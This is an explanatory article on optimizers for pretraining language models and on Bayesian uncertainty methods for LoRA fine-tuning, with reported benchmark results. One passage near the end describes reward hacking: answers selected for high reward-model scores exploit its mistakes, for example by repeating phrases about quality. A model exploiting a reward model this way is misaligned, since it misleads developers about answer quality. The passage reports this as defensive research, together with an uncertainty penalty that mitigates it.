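Suppose a layer's momentum matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It has strength 3 along the direction (1, 1) and strength 1 along (1, −1). Muon's step is the identity matrix, which has strength 1 along both. If the gradients had been steady, AdamW would move all four entries by the same amount, giving a step with strength 2 along (1, 1) and none along (1, −1). Researchers still disagree about why evening out the strengths helps.

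Exact factoring is slow on graphics processors, so Muon approximates it with matrix multiplications. It divides $M$ by its overall size, here $\sqrt{10}$, and then applies a polynomial about five times. Each pass changes a singular value $s$ to $3.4445s - 4.7750s^3 + 2.0315s^5$. In the example, 0.95 and 0.32 become 0.75 and 0.94 after one pass. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) gives the final range of the values as 0.7 to 1.3. They never settle at exactly one, but this is close enough in practice.

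*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that used Muon for most of its parts but kept AdamW for others, including the embedding and output layers.

### Speedups and badly tuned baselines

Optimizer researchers often report a token-equivalent speedup. If Muon reaches some loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion to reach it, Muon's speedup is 1.3×. To estimate how many tokens AdamW would need, they train with AdamW on different amounts of data $D$, fit a curve $L(D) = aD^{-b} + c$ to the final losses, and find the $D$ at which the curve reaches Muon's loss. The speedup doesn't account for how long each step takes.

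Papers on many new optimizers had claimed speedups of about 2× by this measure. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* tested eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on networks of 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. The amount of training text ranged from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount, a common rule of thumb that calls for about 20 tokens per weight. For each optimizer, the researchers changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. They did this for six combinations of network size and amount of data, then retuned only the settings whose best values shifted with scale. They extrapolated the settings for the 1.2-billion-weight networks, and a full search for AdamW at that size lowered the loss by only another 0.003.

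No optimizer achieved more than a 1.4× speedup over an AdamW tuned this thoroughly. Giving every optimizer the same settings would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW.

The undertuned AdamW recipe that inflated earlier claims had a peak learning rate of 0.0006, the same value Shen and colleagues list for AdamW on GPT-2. In the benchmark, the best rate for one of the small networks was 0.008, with about as many tokens per batch as in the GPT-2 runs. That rate may not suit GPT-2, which has a different design, and the best rate can even depend on how well the training program shuffles its text. But a better rate made AdamW nearly twice as fast, and even a fraction of that gain might erase IVON's lead at 125 million parameters.

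Sophia's results in the benchmark are also a reason for caution about IVON. Like IVON, Sophia estimates the curvature for each weight separately and divides by it. Its developers had claimed a 2× speedup, but it had no significant advantage over AdamW on networks with fewer than half a billion weights. The fastest optimizers, Muon, Soap and Kron, all worked on whole matrices.

### Does Muon's advantage last at scale?

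The advantage of these matrix optimizers shrank from about 1.4× at 130 million weights to 1.1× at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, it no longer improved performance on other tasks. After 193 billion tokens, Muon averaged 67.0% on ten tests and AdamW 67.2%. A curve fitted to the results predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. On these results alone, AdamW would remain a good baseline for large models.

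Later work traced part of the decline to weight decay. In many transformer layers, doubling a weight matrix barely changes the output, because a normalization step cancels the change in scale. The output depends mostly on the matrix's direction, and weight decay mainly affects how far each step turns it. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, propose controlling the size of that turn directly. Their method, Hyperball, takes a step of fixed length and then rescales the matrix to its original size. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon with ordinary weight decay had a speedup of about 10%, while Muon with Hyperball had 20–30%, and its lead grew with longer training. At 8 billion weights, Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 nats below AdamW's. But the researchers picked both optimizers' settings by hand for that run, so the result is open to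 the objection made against earlier work in the first benchmark.

*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* reports that Muon's data advantage persists or grows as batches get larger, in tests on models with up to 4 billion weights. Companies use large batches to spread training over more chips, so they may gain more from Muon than the 1.1× figure suggests. Khona and colleagues found the same on larger models, where AdamW performed worse at batch sizes where Muon and a version of Soap still worked well. On a model with 72 billion weights, of which 8 billion are active for any token, Muon finished with a lower loss than AdamW even though its batches were twice as large. The Muon model scored higher on coding (63.5% against 59.0%) but lower on mathematics (80.8% against 84.0%). To save computation, the researchers reused learning rates across optimizers by matching the size of the updates.

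Muon is already becoming a baseline for newer optimizers. In *Variance-Adaptive Muon*, Li, Fan and Li (2026) scale down the momentum entries whose gradients are noisy, then orthogonalize the result. In a model with 1.2 billion weights, their variant needed a quarter fewer steps to reach Muon's final loss.

### Equal data or equal time

Needing fewer tokens helps little if each step takes much longer. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) measured both on one A100 graphics processor. They tried 23 settings per optimizer on each task, then trained with the chosen settings from five random starts. On equal data, Muon won every time. Its test perplexity was 23% lower than AdamW's on a language model with 17.7 million weights and 32% lower on one with 33.6 million.

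Given equal time, AdamW had a better loss than Muon on both language models, by 7.0% and 3.4% averaged over the run, although the two optimizers were nearly tied on the larger model by the end. The optimizer step took up more than half of Muon's training time, compared with about 9% of AdamW's. Muon was also more sensitive to tuning. With one randomly chosen setting, the expected result was 13.7% worse than the best available for Muon and 7.5% worse for AdamW.

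The timing result probably doesn't carry over to large models, as Akhtar and colleagues caution. Orthogonalizing a matrix takes the same amount of computation regardless of batch size, and their language models trained on only 4,096 tokens per step, compared with about 490,000 in the GPT-2 runs with IVON. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* puts the extra computation per step below 10% with a good implementation, about half the time overhead measured for IVON on GPT-2.

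### Where IVON would stand

| Optimizer | Weights | Gain over AdamW on equal data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 17.7 million | 0.27 nats | Akhtar and colleagues |
| Muon | 33.6 million | 0.39 nats | Akhtar and colleagues |
| Best matrix optimizers | 130 million | 1.4× | *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* |
| IVON | 773 million | 0.03 nats | Shen and colleagues |
| Muon with weight decay | 1.2 billion | 1.1× | Wen and colleagues |
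| Muon with Hyperball | 1.2 billion | 1.2× to 1.3× | Wen and colleagues |
| Muon with Hyperball | 8 billion | 0.04 nats | Wen and colleagues |

The first two gains in nats are the logarithms of the perplexity ratios. IVON's gain of 0.03 nats is close to Hyperball's 0.04 and much smaller than the gains of Akhtar and colleagues, but neither comparison means much. The small language models had trained so briefly that their perplexities were still in the hundreds, where losses fall fast and optimizers can differ widely, while GPT-2's perplexity at 773 million weights was about 13.

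Converting IVON's gain into a speedup is no easier. If AdamW's loss fell by 0.1 nats with each doubling of the data, IVON's lead of 0.031 nats would match the gain from 24% more tokens, and if it fell by 0.05 nats, the lead would match the gain from 54% more. Finding the true rate would take AdamW runs of several lengths on the same network and text, but Shen and colleagues trained for only one length. Their networks also saw most of the text several times, so extra training would help less than it would on new text. Any poor tuning of AdamW would also inflate the calculated speedup.

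A direct test would settle the matter, but as of early December 2026 there seems to be no published comparison of IVON with Muon in pretraining. Neither the 2025 benchmark of eleven optimizers nor the 2026 comparisons described above included IVON or any other variational method. The code for the 2025 benchmark is public, so adding IVON with an equally thorough search would be straightforward, though it would take a lot of compute.

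Even if IVON took 10–30% more tokens to reach the same accuracy, someone who needed good uncertainty estimates might accept the extra training. But IVON would not have caught up in accuracy at equal training compute.

### Could there be a Bayesian Muon?

A variational version of Muon could also give Bayesian training the benefits of the new baseline. *The Bayesian Learning Rule* (2021) gives a general recipe for making one. An ordinary optimizer computes the gradient at a single setting of the weights, which roughly approximates the average gradient under a distribution $q$. Computing the gradient at weights sampled from $q$ instead turns the optimizer into a variational method, such as VOGN, IVON's predecessor.

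Variational versions of matrix optimizers predate Muon. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) added weight noise to K-FAC, an optimizer that approximates the curvature of each weight matrix with one factor for its rows and another for its columns. This gives a Gaussian in which weights in the same matrix can be correlated, unlike in IVON's. For a 1,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, the two factors contain 17 million numbers, while a full covariance matrix would contain 16 trillion. A refinement, *Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient* (2018), differs from its non-variational counterpart only in drawing the weights from the approximate posterior $q$.

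Shampoo, a matrix optimizer closely related to Muon, also keeps row and column factors. *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026) notes that an update similar to that of KL-Shampoo, a recent variant, first appeared in work on variational inference. Khona and colleagues show that Shampoo's step reduces to Muon's $UV^\top$ if its running averages are switched off, but a variational method would use those averages to set the spread of the weights. Muon stores only momentum and discards its singular values, so a variational Muon would need a separate estimate of curvature. Shampoo's factors may not be a good substitute, since they come from products of batch gradients. In Shen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the squared batch gradient was the least accurate of the three curvature estimates.

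Parshakova, Gower and Orenstein (2026), in *Stochastic optimization methods through statistical whitening*, do derive Muon from Bayes' rule, but the unknown in their derivation is the direction of the next step. They assume that each batch's gradient is a noisy observation of a true direction $D$, a matrix whose singular values are all one, and that past gradients supply the prior. The posterior is then

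$$p(D \mid G, M_{\text{old}}) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\langle M, D\rangle}{1-\beta}\right)$$

where $M_{\text{old}}$ is the momentum before the new gradient $G$, $M$ is the updated momentum, and $\langle M, D\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Its peak is $UV^\top$, exactly Muon's step. This explains the algorithm neatly, and it led them to a variant that beat Muon in 21 of 24 paired runs on a small GPT model. But training still ends with a single setting of the weights. For the mushrooms, it would express uncertainty about how to adjust the current weights, with no record that settings A and B fit the data equally well.

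*Muon meets Tamed Langevin* (2026) comes closer to a posterior over weights. Langevin methods sample the posterior by adding random noise to downhill steps. Adding the usual noise to a modified step such as Muon's would generally produce samples from the wrong distribution, so the paper constructs new dynamics that preserve the posterior. The resulting sampler is meant to become a smoothed version of Muon as the noise goes to zero. Nobody appears to have pretrained a language model with this sampler, or with a variational version of Muon or Shampoo.

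## Laplace-LoRA: adding uncertainty after fine-tuning

The largest model pretrained with variational learning so far has 773 million weights. In *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) applied a more limited method, Laplace-LoRA, to a model nine times larger. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a pretrained model from Meta with 7 billion weights, in the usual way on small sets of questions, then fitted a Gaussian to only the few weights that fine-tuning had trained. This greatly reduced the model's overconfidence and added little to the training time. It is less clear how much of the improvement required Bayesian inference.

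### LoRA

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model without changing its original weights. Suppose a weight matrix $W_0$ turns an input vector $a$ into an output $h$. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, called an adapter:

$$h = W_0a + BAa$$

$A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns, where the rank $r$ is small (8 in these experiments). A typical attention matrix in Llama-2-7B is 4,096 by 4,096, so it has 16.8 million entries. Its adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 entries. Yang and colleagues put adapters on the query and value matrices of every attention layer and on the output layer, which gave them about 6 million trainable parameters, fewer than one per thousand weights in the model.

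LoRA became popular because it saves memory. Adam keeps running averages that triple the memory needed for the weights alone, and with LoRA it keeps them only for the adapters. Having fewer weights to train helps Bayesian methods even more, but the adapters' 6 million weights are still too many for an exact Gaussian, whose covariance matrix would need about 18 trillion numbers.

### From trained weights to a posterior

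Write $\theta$ for the adapter weights and $L(\theta) = \ln p(D\mid\theta) + \ln p(\theta)$ for the logarithm of their posterior, up to a constant. At the peak $\hat\theta$ the slope is zero, so close to the peak

$$L(\theta) \approx L(\hat\theta) - \tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H\,(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of curvatures. Taking the exponential of both sides gives a Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. This is the Laplace approximation. If the prior is a Gaussian around zero with variance $1/\lambda$ for each weight, it adds $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, and the covariance is

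$$\Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

with $F$ the curvature that comes from the data.

The true second derivatives of a neural network can have the wrong sign in some directions, and then no Gaussian exists. Yang and colleagues therefore use the Fisher information, which is never negative:

$$F = \sum_n \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x_n,\hat\theta)}\left[g_n g_n^\top\right], \qquad g_n = \nabla_\theta \ln p(y\mid x_n,\hat\theta)$$

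The answers $y$ in this formula come from the model's own predictions, not from the labels. If a two-class model gives one class probability $p$, the gradient for a weight that adds directly to the logit is $1-p$ with probability $p$ and $-p$ otherwise, so its average square is $p(1-p)$. That is 0.106 at a confidence of 0.88 and 0.020 at 0.98. The more confident the model is on its training questions, the less curvature they contribute and the wider the posterior, which helps the method counteract overconfidence.

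Yang and colleagues store $F$ using K-FAC, the approximation with one factor for a matrix's inputs and another for its outputs. If a layer has input $a$ and the gradient at its output is $u$, one example contributes $(aa^\top)\otimes(uu^\top)$ to that layer's block, where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. K-FAC averages the two parts separately, which loses some information. If the squared input and squared gradient are 1 and 4 on one example and 3 and 0 on another, the average product is 2, while the product of the averages is 4. K-FAC also ignores correlations between layers. But factoring shrinks the block for $A$ from about a billion entries to one 8 by 8 matrix and one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

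The larger of these is as big as the frozen weight matrix, so storing it would cancel LoRA's memory savings. Yang and colleagues keep only its strongest directions, for instance ten. As each new vector arrives, they append it to the current estimate, recompute the main directions and drop the weakest, so they never build the full matrix.

### Choosing the prior

The prior precision $\lambda$ is still undetermined. Yang and colleagues choose the value that maximizes the approximate evidence,

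$$\ln p(D) \approx L(\hat\theta) + \tfrac{P}{2}\ln 2\pi + \tfrac12\ln|\Sigma|$$

where $P$ is the number of adapter weights. A very broad prior wastes probability on settings the data rule out, while a very narrow one makes the trained weights implausible. For a single weight with $\hat\theta = 0.1$ and a data curvature of 100, the best $\lambda$ is about 62, and the posterior's standard deviation is 0.079 instead of the 0.1 that the data alone would give. This needs no validation set, which helps when labelled examples are scarce.

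The formula assumes that $\hat\theta$ is a peak of the posterior, but in these experiments it wasn't quite one. Fine-tuning used no weight decay, so nothing pulled the weights toward the prior, and training for the main results stopped after a fixed 5,000 steps. In *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, Antorán Cabiscol (2024) identifies early stopping, stochastic optimization and normalization layers as incompatible with this way of setting the prior, and develops corrections.

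Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, object that the evidence method chooses the prior from the outcome of fine-tuning, when a prior should describe which changes are plausible beforehand. They instead estimate the prior from the pretrained model's errors. If one random change to the weights had produced all the new labels, the errors on different examples would be correlated, and the strength of the correlation would indicate the size of the change. On RoBERTa-large, an older text model, this gave better NLL and calibration than choosing the prior by evidence.

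### From the posterior to a probability

Laplace-LoRA does not run the network with many sampled adapters. It replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around the trained weights:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\hat\theta}(x) + J(x)(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

$J(x)$ holds the derivative of every logit with respect to every adapter weight. Since $\theta$ is Gaussian, the logits are now Gaussian too. Their mean is the ordinary model's logits, and their covariance is $\Lambda(x) = J\Sigma J^\top$. The method draws logits from this distribution, turns each draw into probabilities and averages the probabilities.

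For two classes, a shortcut called the probit approximation gives nearly the same answer without sampling. It divides the logit $z$ by a number that depends on its variance $v$:

$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

A logit of 4 means 98% confidence. With a variance of 16, the divisor is 2.7, which lowers the logit to 1.48 and the confidence to about 81%. With a variance of 1, confidence falls only to 97%. Unlike temperature scaling, which uses one divisor for all inputs, Laplace-LoRA uses a different one for each. Yang and colleagues still sample, because the shortcut did worse with more than two classes. It ignores how the logits vary together, so it counts a shift shared by all of them as uncertainty, even though such a shift doesn't change the probabilities.

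The mushroom example illustrates the effect of input-dependent variance. Suppose the two weights can take any value, with a broad prior ($\lambda = 0.01$), and training ended on setting A, which uses only colour. The training data constrain the sum of the weights fairly well, because the red spotted mushroom has both features, but leave their difference almost unconstrained. The table gives the probability of poison, calculated with the probit formula.

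| Curvature used | Red and spotted (in the training data) | Red, no spots (new) |
|---|---|---|
| None (point estimate) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Kronecker-factored | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Diagonal | 0.67 | 0.72 |

With Kronecker factors, which are exact here, the model's confidence is lower for the unfamiliar mushroom than for the familiar one. A diagonal approximation, like a mean-field Gaussian, cannot represent the trade-off between the two weights, so it gives the unfamiliar mushroom the higher confidence. However wide the Gaussian is, Laplace keeps the probability for the new mushroom above 0.5, because the Gaussian is centred on A. The rival setting B can lower the model's confidence, but it never counts as an equally good explanation.

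Linearization also limits which tasks are practical. Computing $J$ requires a separate gradient for every possible answer, which is easy with four options. Generating text would require roughly 32,000 gradients at every step, one for each token in Llama-2's vocabulary. All of the Llama-2 tests were multiple-choice or true-or-false.

### Six reasoning datasets

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on six sets of common-sense and science questions, each with fewer than 10,000 training examples. The table shows results after 5,000 steps, with ECE in percent. The ensemble consists of three separately trained adapters.

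| Dataset | ECE: standard | ECE: ensemble | ECE: Laplace | NLL: standard | NLL: ensemble | NLL: Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 31.2 | 24.7 | 2.1 | 3.15 | 2.46 | 0.60 |
| ARC-Challenge | 31.0 | 21.9 | 7.4 | 3.28 | 2.32 | 0.88 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.4 | 9.9 | 5.4 | 1.26 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Winogrande-medium | 23.0 | 17.9 | 7.4 | 1.51 | 1.18 | 0.63 |
| OpenBookQA | 16.1 | 13.3 | 6.4 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
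| BoolQ | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Laplace-LoRA hardly changed accuracy. On Winogrande-small, accuracy was 67.4% before and 67.3% after, and the largest drop was one percentage point, on ARC-Challenge. The ensemble was slightly more accurate than Laplace-LoRA on all six datasets but remained badly overconfident on most of them.

Winogrande questions have two options, so giving each a 50% probability would score an NLL of 0.69. The fine-tuned model scored 3.15, which is much worse. Laplace-LoRA reduced this to 0.60, but giving 67% to whichever answer the model rated more likely would have scored about 0.63. Most of the gain therefore came from correcting the model's overall level of confidence, and much less from distinguishing hard questions from easy ones.

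Most of the uncertainty came from adapters below the output layer. A version that treated only the output layer's adapter as uncertain left ECE at 22.8% on Winogrande-small and barely helped on three other datasets. Results were more mixed for a second model, Mistral-7B. Laplace-LoRA lowered its NLL on every dataset, but ECE rose from 16.1% to 21.8% on ARC-Challenge and from 8.5% to 21.6% on ARC-Easy, probably because its predictions became underconfident.

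### Against temperature scaling

Temperature scaling needs held-out data, so Yang and colleagues ran a second comparison in which they set aside a fifth of the training examples. They used these examples to tune the temperature and Laplace-LoRA's prior, and to pick the best checkpoint.

| Dataset | ECE: temperature | ECE: Laplace | NLL: standard | NLL: temperature | NLL: Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
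| Winogrande-small | 12.8 | 7.8 | 2.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4.6 | 7.5 | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.7 | 3.4 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Winogrande-medium | 6.3 | 4.8 | 2.43 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| OpenBookQA | 7.2 | 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| BoolQ | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Laplace-LoRA has the better NLL on all six datasets, by 0.01 to 0.05, and the better ECE on five. The advantage looks real, but tuning a single number achieves about 97% of the total reduction in NLL across the six datasets, though less than half of the reduction on OpenBookQA.

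The experiments with diagonal curvature support the same conclusion. When the prior was set using the evidence, diagonal curvature often failed, as it did for the mushrooms. ECE on BoolQ rose from 4.0% to 17.0%, and accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell by three points. When the prior was set using validation data, the diagonal version did about as well as the Kronecker-factored one. A tuned $\lambda$ behaves rather like a temperature. It widens or narrows all the logit distributions until the overall confidence is right, and the correlations between weights then matter little on familiar questions. Yang and colleagues noticed something similar in the output-layer version, which performed well when tuned on validation data, but with far more uncertainty in the last layer than Bayesian inference would assign.

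Laplace-LoRA keeps one practical advantage, because users can train on all their labelled examples and still get calibrated probabilities. Laplace-LoRA in the first table has lower NLL than temperature scaling in the second on four datasets and higher NLL on two, though the checkpoints also differ.

### Unfamiliar questions

A separate divisor for each input should help most when the test questions cover a different subject from the training data. Yang and colleagues took the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and tested it on the two ARC datasets and on four subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. With the prior chosen using the model evidence, Laplace-LoRA cut ECE from 34.2% to 15.8% on computer science and from 34.2% to 17.9% on health.

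The model was still far too confident. Guessing evenly among four options gives an NLL of 1.39, and Laplace-LoRA did worse than that on engineering (1.58), law (1.74) and health (1.50). It did better only on computer science (1.35).

With validation data, Laplace-LoRA and temperature scaling again performed similarly. Laplace-LoRA had lower ECE on both ARC datasets (5.5% against 9.4% on ARC-Challenge) and on computer science and engineering, but slightly higher ECE on law and health. It improved NLL by at most 0.05, no more than on familiar questions. If the Gaussian captured what the model had not learned, Laplace-LoRA's lead should have grown as the questions became less familiar.

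### Why fine-tune, and what it costs

Yang and colleagues argue that Bayesian methods can help more in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because fine-tuned models are often badly calibrated, the data are scarce enough to leave real uncertainty, and fine-tuning takes so little computation that adding some is practical. Measuring the curvature ten times during a run added 2% to the training time on Winogrande-small and 14% on OpenBookQA. Only one measurement is needed, so they estimate the true overhead at around 1%, with 1–5% more memory. Prediction is harder to scale, and *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports high memory use and inconsistent results.

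*Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* argues that the benefits of Bayesian inference in pretraining are unclear, because the datasets are enormous and large pretrained models already seem reasonably well calibrated. If so, IVON's success on GPT-2 may add little. Good average calibration doesn't quite settle the question, though, because a well-calibrated network can still have missed a rival explanation like setting B. Laplace-LoRA cannot find such gaps in what the model learned during pretraining, because it treats all 7 billion original weights as known exactly.

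### Later uses

*Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (Jiang and Park, 2026) applies the idea to a pretrained model without fine-tuning it. Diffusion language models can fill in masked tokens in any order. They usually start with the tokens whose predictions are most confident, so a confident mistake distorts every later step. Jiang and Park center the Gaussian on the released model, sample several adapters, and fill in the tokens whose averaged predictions are least uncertain. On models of about 7 billion weights, this method reduced calibration error without losing accuracy, and a posterior fitted on one set of programming problems also helped on another.

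The data inform only part of that posterior. $B$ is zero at the center, so changing $A$ alone has no effect on the model. The curvature for $A$ is then zero, and $A$ keeps the prior's spread. But Jiang and Park do show that a Laplace posterior can be used to generate text by sampling weights, which requires extra runs of the network.

Another application, closer to AI safety, is to reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers people prefer. Developers then use the scores to select a language model's answers or to train the model. Selecting hard enough for high scores finds answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an answer that repeats phrases about ensuring quality and integrity. The reward model scored it 7.1, while a larger model used to judge true quality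 scored it −0.9.

They added Laplace-LoRA to the reward model and subtracted a penalty from each score in proportion to its variance. Suppose one answer scores 5 with variance 4 and another scores 4 with variance 0.5. With a penalty of half the variance, the scores become 3 and 3.75, so the second answer now ranks higher. They tested this by picking the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Without the penalty, true quality eventually fell as the number of candidates grew, and the penalty considerably reduced this decline. An ensemble of reward models also helped, and adding Laplace-LoRA to the ensemble helped further. This is direct evidence that the uncertainty can flag unfamiliar inputs, which the MMLU results barely showed. However, the reward model had only 70 million weights, and another model judged the answers instead of a person.

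Other researchers have tried to improve the Gaussian. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) places a small square matrix between LoRA's two thin ones and treats only that matrix as uncertain. At rank 8, it has 64 entries, compared with 65,536 in the adapter. Antorán Cabiscol instead applied linearized Laplace to all 25 million weights of ResNet-50, an image network, without assuming that any of them were independent. The method avoids storing the covariance by solving an optimization problem to draw each sample from the posterior.

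### Curvature for much larger models

Laplace needs an invertible curvature matrix, and researchers have already computed such matrices for influence functions in models far larger than Llama-2-7B. Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted for more. They do this by multiplying the example's gradient by the inverse curvature, which also gives Laplace its covariance. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes this calculation for language models with up to 52 billion weights.

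It used EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC that keeps the directions given by the two factors but remeasures the curvature along each one. This corrects errors like the 4 in place of 2 in the earlier example. The calculation covered only the MLP layers, which contain most of a transformer's weights, and treated the attention layers as fixed. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reported that this omission lowered the accuracy score of the estimates from 0.612 to 0.523 on a model with about 1.6 million such weights. EK-FAC was still in regular use in 2026, for example in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*.

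In principle, adding a prior to these matrices would give a Laplace posterior over most of the weights of a very large model. But influence functions mainly serve to rank training examples, and the ranking stays the same if every curvature is wrong by the same factor. In a posterior, though, if the curvature is four times too small, every standard deviation set by the data is twice too large, which changes the model's confidence.

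## Learning the adapter's distribution during fine-tuning

Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian around an adapter produced by ordinary fine-tuning. If that adapter has overfitted, the Gaussian can make its predictions less confident but cannot change the adapter itself. Variational methods learn the centre and spread of the distribution together, so the random draws during training also affect the final weights. Three research groups tried this on LoRA adapters in 2024 and 2025. One of them found that a single noise level, chosen after training, worked about as well as millions of learned ones, which makes it less clear that the learned spreads describe uncertainty.

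### BLoB: a spread for every entry of A

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, give every entry of the adapter's $A$ matrix its own mean and standard deviation. Each training step draws a weight matrix

$$W = W_0 + B\,(M + \Omega \circ E)$$

where $W_0$ is the frozen matrix, $M$ holds the means, $\Omega$ holds the standard deviations, $E$ is fresh standard normal noise and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. Backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, then adjusts $M$, $\Omega$ and $B$ to lower the variational objective.

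BLoB draws the entries of $A$ independently, but the resulting weights in $W$ are correlated. Suppose the rank is 1 and $B$ has entries 2 and 1. If the noise raises an entry of $A$ by 0.1, one weight in the corresponding column of $W$ rises by 0.2 and the other by 0.1.

$B$ has no noise because LoRA starts it at zero so that fine-tuning begins from the unchanged pretrained model. Adding equal noise to both matrices made training fail on every dataset. The noise's standard deviations start small, and the KL penalty has to increase them toward the prior before fine-tuning ends. With the usual formula for keeping a standard deviation positive, a simulation of the penalty alone took nearly 100,000 steps to converge. Wang and colleagues made each standard deviation the square of a learned number, which cut this to about 5,000 steps, the length of a fine-tuning run.

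They tested BLoB with Llama-2-7B on the six question sets used for Laplace-LoRA. The table averages their results over the six.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 77.7% | 18.1% | 1.53 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 77.3% | 19.3% | 1.48 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 76.8% | 11.8% | 0.65 |
| BLoB, mean weights | 78.7% | 12.1% | 0.69 |
| BLoB, 10 draws | 77.6% | 5.1% | 0.53 |

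The mean weights alone give more than four fifths of BLoB's reduction in NLL, so most of that reduction comes from noise during training, apparently because it prevents overfitting. Averaging over draws of the weights gives about half of the reduction in ECE, but accuracy is a point lower than with the mean weights.

Standard fine-tuning had plenty of time to overfit, since its 5,000 steps amount to 31 passes over the 640 training questions in Winogrande-small. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues stopped after five passes and used a higher learning rate. The NLL of standard fine-tuning on Winogrande-small fell from 3.17 to 0.82 with almost the same accuracy, while BLoB scored 0.65. Wang and colleagues did not compare BLoB with temperature scaling. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski and colleagues later found that temperature scaling is often competitive on these question sets.

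BLoB had no clear lead on unfamiliar subjects. After fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, its NLL on college chemistry was 1.38, about the same as assigning equal probability to each of four options. Laplace-LoRA and the ensemble had lower NLLs, at 1.35 and 1.28.

Training BLoB took 10–18% longer than training standard LoRA and used 2–13% more memory. Prediction with ten draws from the adapter's distribution took about ten times as long as with standard LoRA, but Laplace-LoRA was slower still. On the ARC-Challenge test set, prediction took 5 seconds with the standard adapter, 45 with BLoB and 445 with Laplace-LoRA.

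### Training-Free Bayesianization: one noise level for the whole model

The same group then asked whether the learned spreads were necessary. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, start from any trained adapter and add noise without further training:

1. Factor $B$ into directions and strengths $d_1, \dots, d_r$, and rotate $A$ to match, so that row $i$ of the new $A$ reaches the weight matrix multiplied by $d_i$. The product $BA$ doesn't change.
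2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma/d_i$ to row $i$. With strengths of 2 and 0.5 and a $\sigma$ of 0.01, the rows get noise of 0.005 and 0.02, and both contribute noise of 0.01 to $W$.
3. Find the largest $\sigma$ that changes the loss on 500 training examples by no more than 0.3%. Every layer shares this one $\sigma$, so a search of at most five rounds is enough.

On Llama-3.1-8B, adding this noise lowered the average NLL of standard adapters over the six question sets from about 0.73 to 0.55. BLoB reached 0.39. Shi and colleagues also got 0.39 when they kept BLoB's means, discarded all its learned standard deviations and searched for a single $\sigma$ instead. The result was the same when they gave every entry of $A$ the same noise, with no division by $d_i$. BLoB's advantage over a standard adapter with added noise therefore came from its means, and learning a separate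 standard deviation for each entry made almost no difference.

Shi and colleagues report that their search is up to five times faster than BLoB. On BoolQ, the largest dataset, it took 24 minutes, while BLoB took 121. However, the search needs a trained adapter, and training one took another 108 minutes, so the whole process took slightly longer than BLoB. The method saves time for someone who already has the adapter.

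### ScalaBL: eight random numbers per layer

Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models via Stochastic Variational Subspace Inference*, go further and make only $r$ numbers random in each layer, where $r$ is the adapter's rank. Their method, ScalaBL, places these numbers between the two adapter matrices:

$$W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(s_\mu + s_\sigma \circ \varepsilon)\,A$$

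Each random number scales one column of $B$ and the matching row of $A$. ScalaBL learns the means $s_\mu$ and standard deviations $s_\sigma$ of these numbers, and $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. $A$ and $B$ are point estimates.

On Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, ScalaBL made 456 numbers random and BLoB about 1.6 million. Their average NLLs were 0.30 and 0.29, compared with 0.88 for standard fine-tuning. So BLoB's extra flexibility helped very little on these questions.

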